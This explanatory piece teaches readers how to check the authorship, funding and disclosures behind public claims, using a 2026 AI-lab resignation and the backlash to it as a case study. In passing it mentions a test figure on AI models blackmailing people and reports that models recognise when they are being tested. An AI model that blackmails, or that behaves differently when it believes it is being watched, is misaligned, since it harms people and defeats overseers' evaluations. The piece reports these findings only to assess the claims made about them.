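An unpaid speaker can't prove that nobody paid them, but readers can still find out a good deal about who is talking. Most of the records are free, and some checks take only a minute or two. A reader who just wants to know whether Democrats wrote the AI OVERWATCH Act can look up its sponsors on Congress's website and stop there. For harder cases, this order works well:

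1. Find the original post, paper or document. It shows what the speaker actually claimed and under what conditions, such as the contrived set-up behind the 96% blackmail figure. If the author has deleted it, the Internet Archive may have a copy. The original can still be wrong, of course.
2. Identify the author and their employer. Real people usually leave traces that somebody else created, such as a staff page or a co-authored paper. "Michael Chen" of Acutus had none. But an expert who may not exist can collect dozens of press quotations, and a real person's employer doesn't tell you whether they are speaking for it.
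3. Look up the funders. Public records can connect a message to a donor, but the trail often ends at a dark-money group or a marketing agency.
4. Look for a disclosure on the post, under the video, at the end of the article or on the organisation's website, and compare it with what the third step turned up. If the two differ, the audience didn't get the whole story. A missing label shows little by itself, because most speakers have no payment to disclose and American law lets many paid political posts go unlabelled.
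5. See what people with opposite interests say. A concession from an opponent is worth more than praise from an ally. Sometimes apparent opponents share an interest, though. An AI company and its fiercest critic may both benefit from describing a model as alarmingly powerful.
6. Judge the claim on its evidence. Read the bill, look at the data, and see whether anyone has repeated the test. Only this step bears directly on whether the claim is true, but it won't settle a forecast about something that has never happened.

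For the third step, the main American records are:

| Record | What a reader can find | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Election Commission reports | Donors to super PACs, and the companies those committees pay | Donors behind a nonprofit; the companies' subcontractors |
| Form 990, a nonprofit's annual tax form | Leaders' pay, grants to other groups, the five best-paid contractors | Donors' names; recent months |
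| Form 990-PF, the version for private foundations | The grants a foundation paid and the investments it holds | Money the same donor gives through a company or in person |
| Federal lobbying reports | The client, the lobbyists, the sum and often the bills | Which side of a bill the client took; campaigns aimed at the public |
| Campaign-finance trackers | Election data sorted by industry or cause | Hidden donors; the reasons for a doubtful classification |

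A nonprofit can usually hide its donors, but a foundation has to list the groups it funds. A reader can therefore often find out more by guessing which foundation funds a nonprofit and searching that foundation's tax filing for the nonprofit's name than by starting with the nonprofit's own filing.

### Trials of lateral reading

Much of this procedure is lateral reading, or judging a source by leaving it and looking at what others say about it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford noticed the habit while watching 10 professional fact checkers, 10 historians and 25 undergraduates evaluate websites. One site, which carried an article on the minimum wage, belonged to a think tank run by a public relations firm that worked for the restaurant industry. All the fact checkers found the connection, but many of the historians and students missed it because they stayed on the site and studied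 it closely.

Schools can teach lateral reading, the habit of leaving a page to check its source. In a field trial across an urban school district, Wineburg and colleagues had ordinary teachers give six 50-minute lessons in government classes. The 271 students who took them improved significantly more at judging online sources than 228 students in matched classes. Jessica Brodsky and colleagues ran a similar trial in a college civics course, with 136 students in classes that taught lateral reading and 94 in the usual course. At the end, the students taught lateral reading were more likely to use it and to judge correctly whether a source was trustworthy, though some still didn't use it on any of the test problems.

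Neither trial assigned individual students at random, so differences between the classes might explain part of the gains. The students were also doing exercises for a course, so the trials don't show whether they would check an annoying post in their free time. Brodsky and colleagues didn't know whether the improvement would last.

Searching online can also mislead a reader. In one of a set of experiments that Kevin Aslett and colleagues published in *Nature*, searching for information about recent news articles made people 19% more likely to believe the false ones. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned unreliable sites, and pasting in the article's headline made such results more likely. A reader should therefore search for the author, the owner and the funder instead of the headline. This matters most when a story is only a few days old and nearly everything written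 about it repeats the same story.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone before the decade ends, and added that this "is not a marketing stunt."

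*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an interview with Coxon for Axios, reported that the announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day. By 13 September it had 169 million, which *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) calculates was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received. By 25 September it had 173 million (Johnston, 2026, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*), so about two-thirds of the views came in roughly the first day. Someone who sees a post three times can add three views, so these totals are not the number of people who saw it.

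The first step of the procedure turns up two paraphrases that make Evan Hubinger's warning stronger. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and estimated the risk of extinction at ">10% within the next decade". In paddo's summary this became over 10% "this decade", which moves the end of the period from about 2036 to about 2030. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him accurately, but then paraphrases him as saying that Anthropic isn't on a path to a plan at all.

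Stanciuc is more careful with Coxon's own argument. Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they are under, not that it was fake. He said researchers who can see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

Coxon's identity and employers are easy to confirm, but his job history is less impressive than "Anthropic whistleblower" suggests. He had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Mills that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but was worried about what racing would lead to. Pearl (2026) points out in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* that, by his own account, Coxon wasn't revealing any secrets about what industry leaders believe.

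Coxon's finances are some evidence in his favour. Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before they can keep any of their shares, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. He still holds equity in OpenAI, so he could profit if frightening talk makes AI companies more valuable, as some cynics believe. But accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives seems unlikely to raise its share price.

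Leaving early cost him money, which someone who mainly wanted money would have avoided by waiting two months. It's hard to say how much without knowing what the shares were worth. He also gained something by leaving. Pearl reports that he was considering a career in independent commentary, or at an auditing or regulatory body, if the worst didn't happen. Pearl thinks he'll have more choices than he did before the thread.

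A reader can check whether people with opposing interests accept a commentator's claims. Anthropic was seven weeks from publishing its prospectus and had good reason to dispute a claim that it was acting irresponsibly. But according to paddo, colleagues called the thread "broadly accurate", and chief executive Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". paddo concludes that the disagreement "was never about the facts".

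That goes too far. Hubinger agreed that people at Anthropic believe in the danger, which would suit the company if warnings are marketing. He also wrote that Anthropic "is trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge of irresponsibility. The most credible part of his reply is the admission that the company has no plan, because that seems unlikely to help sell shares.

The last step is to assess each of Coxon's claims separately. The claim that people building AI fear it could kill everyone has good support, at least for some senior people. The claim that the companies are acting irresponsibly is partly a judgement. Readers don't need to trust Coxon to assess his argument about racing, because they can consider for themselves whether companies under that pressure would cut corners. The claim that AI will kill everyone by 2030 is a forecast, and nothing in his biography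 can show whether it is correct.

One of his firsthand observations is easier to check. He told Mills that models now recognise when someone is testing them, and called this "just a daily fact" of the work. Anthropic had reported similar behaviour in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that sometimes wrote during tests that it thought it was being tested.

### The charge that he was part of a campaign

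A week after the resignation, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote that he had first taken the story more or less at face value and then changed his mind. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) describes Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people in all areas). Goertzel alleges that Coxon belonged to an organised ideological group before he joined either company, and that the group helped him choose the timing and orchestrate the publicity.

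Yet Goertzel, a critic, also grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt", which is the kind of concession to look for in the fifth step. It also shows that the charge has little to do with sincerity. Someone who had worried about AI for years before taking a job at OpenAI is, if anything, less likely to be pretending. But readers who pictured a programmer suddenly alarmed by his own work would be mistaken, and they might reasonably give his warning less weight as a fresh discovery.

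There was certainly some planning. Pearl notes that Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, and he soon gave interviews to Axios, WIRED and Time. But one person can arrange an exclusive by email.

On 24 September the media company Pirate Wires made a more specific allegation on X. It wrote that Coxon had insisted he wasn't working with any third-party organisations, but that "familiar sources" said his interviews were being booked by DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates. One source also said that DEY. had arranged interviews in advance for Nate Soares, another prominent safety advocate, to overlap with Coxon's announcement. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026) reposts the Pirate Wires announcement on the forum Free Republic.

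If DEY. was already booking Coxon's interviews when he made that denial, it was misleading at best, but he might have been telling the truth if the firm offered help only after the thread took off. The announcement doesn't date the denial or the bookings, so a reader can't tell from it which happened first. The claim about Soares is more serious because it would mean that the firm knew about the resignation beforehand, but its only source is one unnamed person. Even if the claim is right, it wouldn't show that the firm planned the resignation, because Coxon or a journalist could have told the firm about it in advance.

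The announcement includes no reply from Coxon or DEY., and doesn't identify anyone who paid the firm. One later headline promised "receipts", but the announcement offers only sources. People who expect a lot of press attention often hire publicists, and doing so wouldn't make Coxon's warning insincere or false. It would still be worth disclosing, especially after he had been asked.

By late October the allegation had grown to cover much more than Coxon's resignation. In *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, Wang (2026) alleges "a premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Wang describes a network of political committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups. Many such groups do plan campaigns, and some announce them in press releases, but describing the network can't show whether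 they planned Coxon's resignation.

The accusers have interests and connections too. Goertzel founded SingularityNET, which is trying to build AGI. Mike Solana, who founded Pirate Wires, is a longtime executive at Founders Fund, the investor Peter Thiel's firm. Thiel also co-founded The Stanford Review. This shared link is very weak evidence that the two publications coordinated their stories. Coxon's friendships with effective altruists are likewise weak evidence of a plan.

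### Who was behind the backlash

Johnston asked the same question about the people attacking Coxon and other critics of AI. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for a while but spiked after Coxon resigned and Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier".

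Johnston concludes that an "overlapping web" of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives generated and amplified much of the backlash. The organisations he names include Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the anti-regulation group Alliance for the Future, the dark-money group Innovation Council Action, which is linked to David Sacks, and the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. The White House took part openly by reposting a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

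Johnston also found that people with no known industry ties, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, posted heavily. A few, such as Jim Stewartson, were on the left and thought the safety fears were industry hype. So at least part of the backlash was probably organic.

The study is useful as a map of who was talking. It is much weaker as evidence of a coordinated campaign:

- A spike after the resignation is what we would expect either way, because a post with 173 million views gives a lot of people something to argue with.
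- Johnston searched for attacks on AI safety, so his sample can't show how the attackers compare with other people who post about AI. Suppose 60% of the accounts had industry ties (an invented figure). That would be striking if 10% of all prominent commentators on AI had such ties, but unremarkable if 55% did.
- AI tools helped to gather the tweets and find the accounts. Without a measured error rate, readers can't tell how many sarcastic or neutral tweets ended up in the totals.
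- Ties to a group aren't payment. An employee of Leading the Future who attacks effective altruism under their own name is doing open advocacy, whatever one thinks of the argument.

If Johnston ran the same search on Coxon's supporters, he would probably find many people who work for safety nonprofits or receive their grants, all posting in the same week. He acknowledges that well-funded groups are promoting warnings about AI, and writes that the accusation "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He would have to run that second search to show that it fits them "just as much". His study also has nothing like Urban Legend's tracked links, so it offers only modest support for coordination, the first step on the scale from coordination to vendor to client.

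Readers can also check individual claims in the backlash. On 14 September, Bass (2026) announced on X that he had conducted "an audit of Anthropic's finances" and called for a congressional investigation. He said the foundation Good Ventures holds Anthropic shares that came from Dustin Moskovitz and grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Good Ventures funds organisations that fund METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models. He concluded, "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll."

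A reader can check the shares and the grants in Good Ventures' Form 990-PF. If Bass is right about them, METR has an indirect conflict of interest that readers should know about. But a payroll would mean that Anthropic pays METR, and the money he describes comes from a shareholder's foundation through other organisations. He also argues that METR can't risk disrupting Anthropic's growth. If so, METR's critical review of an Anthropic risk report in May is hard to explain.

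### Five questions for both sides

| Question | Coxon's resignation | The backlash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who made it? | Documented: Coxon, under his own name, with an exclusive to the Wall Street Journal. Alleged: an organised group helped (Goertzel) | Documented: the White House, people with industry ties and people with no known ties. Alleged: a concerted campaign (Johnston) |
| Who paid for it? | Unknown. Alleged: DEY. booked his interviews (Pirate Wires, from unnamed sources), with no payer named | Unknown for the individual posts |
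| Was that disclosed? | Documented: he disclosed his employers and his OpenAI equity. Alleged: he concealed DEY.'s help | Unknown, because nobody has shown which posts, if any, were paid for |
| Does the speaker believe it? | Unknown, though the equity he gave up and Goertzel's concession both favour sincerity | Unknown, and probably different for different people |
| Is it true? | Documented: senior people at Anthropic share his fear. Unknown: whether the fear is justified | Documented: many safety groups share donors. Alleged: those donors manufactured the concern. Unknown: whether AI is as safe as some of the posts imply |

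Tax forms might eventually show who paid DEY. If a nonprofit paid the firm in September 2026 and keeps its accounts by calendar year, its form for that year is due in May 2027, or in November with the usual extension. The form would name DEY. only if the firm was among the nonprofit's five best-paid contractors and received more than $100,000. If Coxon paid the firm himself, or the firm worked for free, no public form would show the arrangement.
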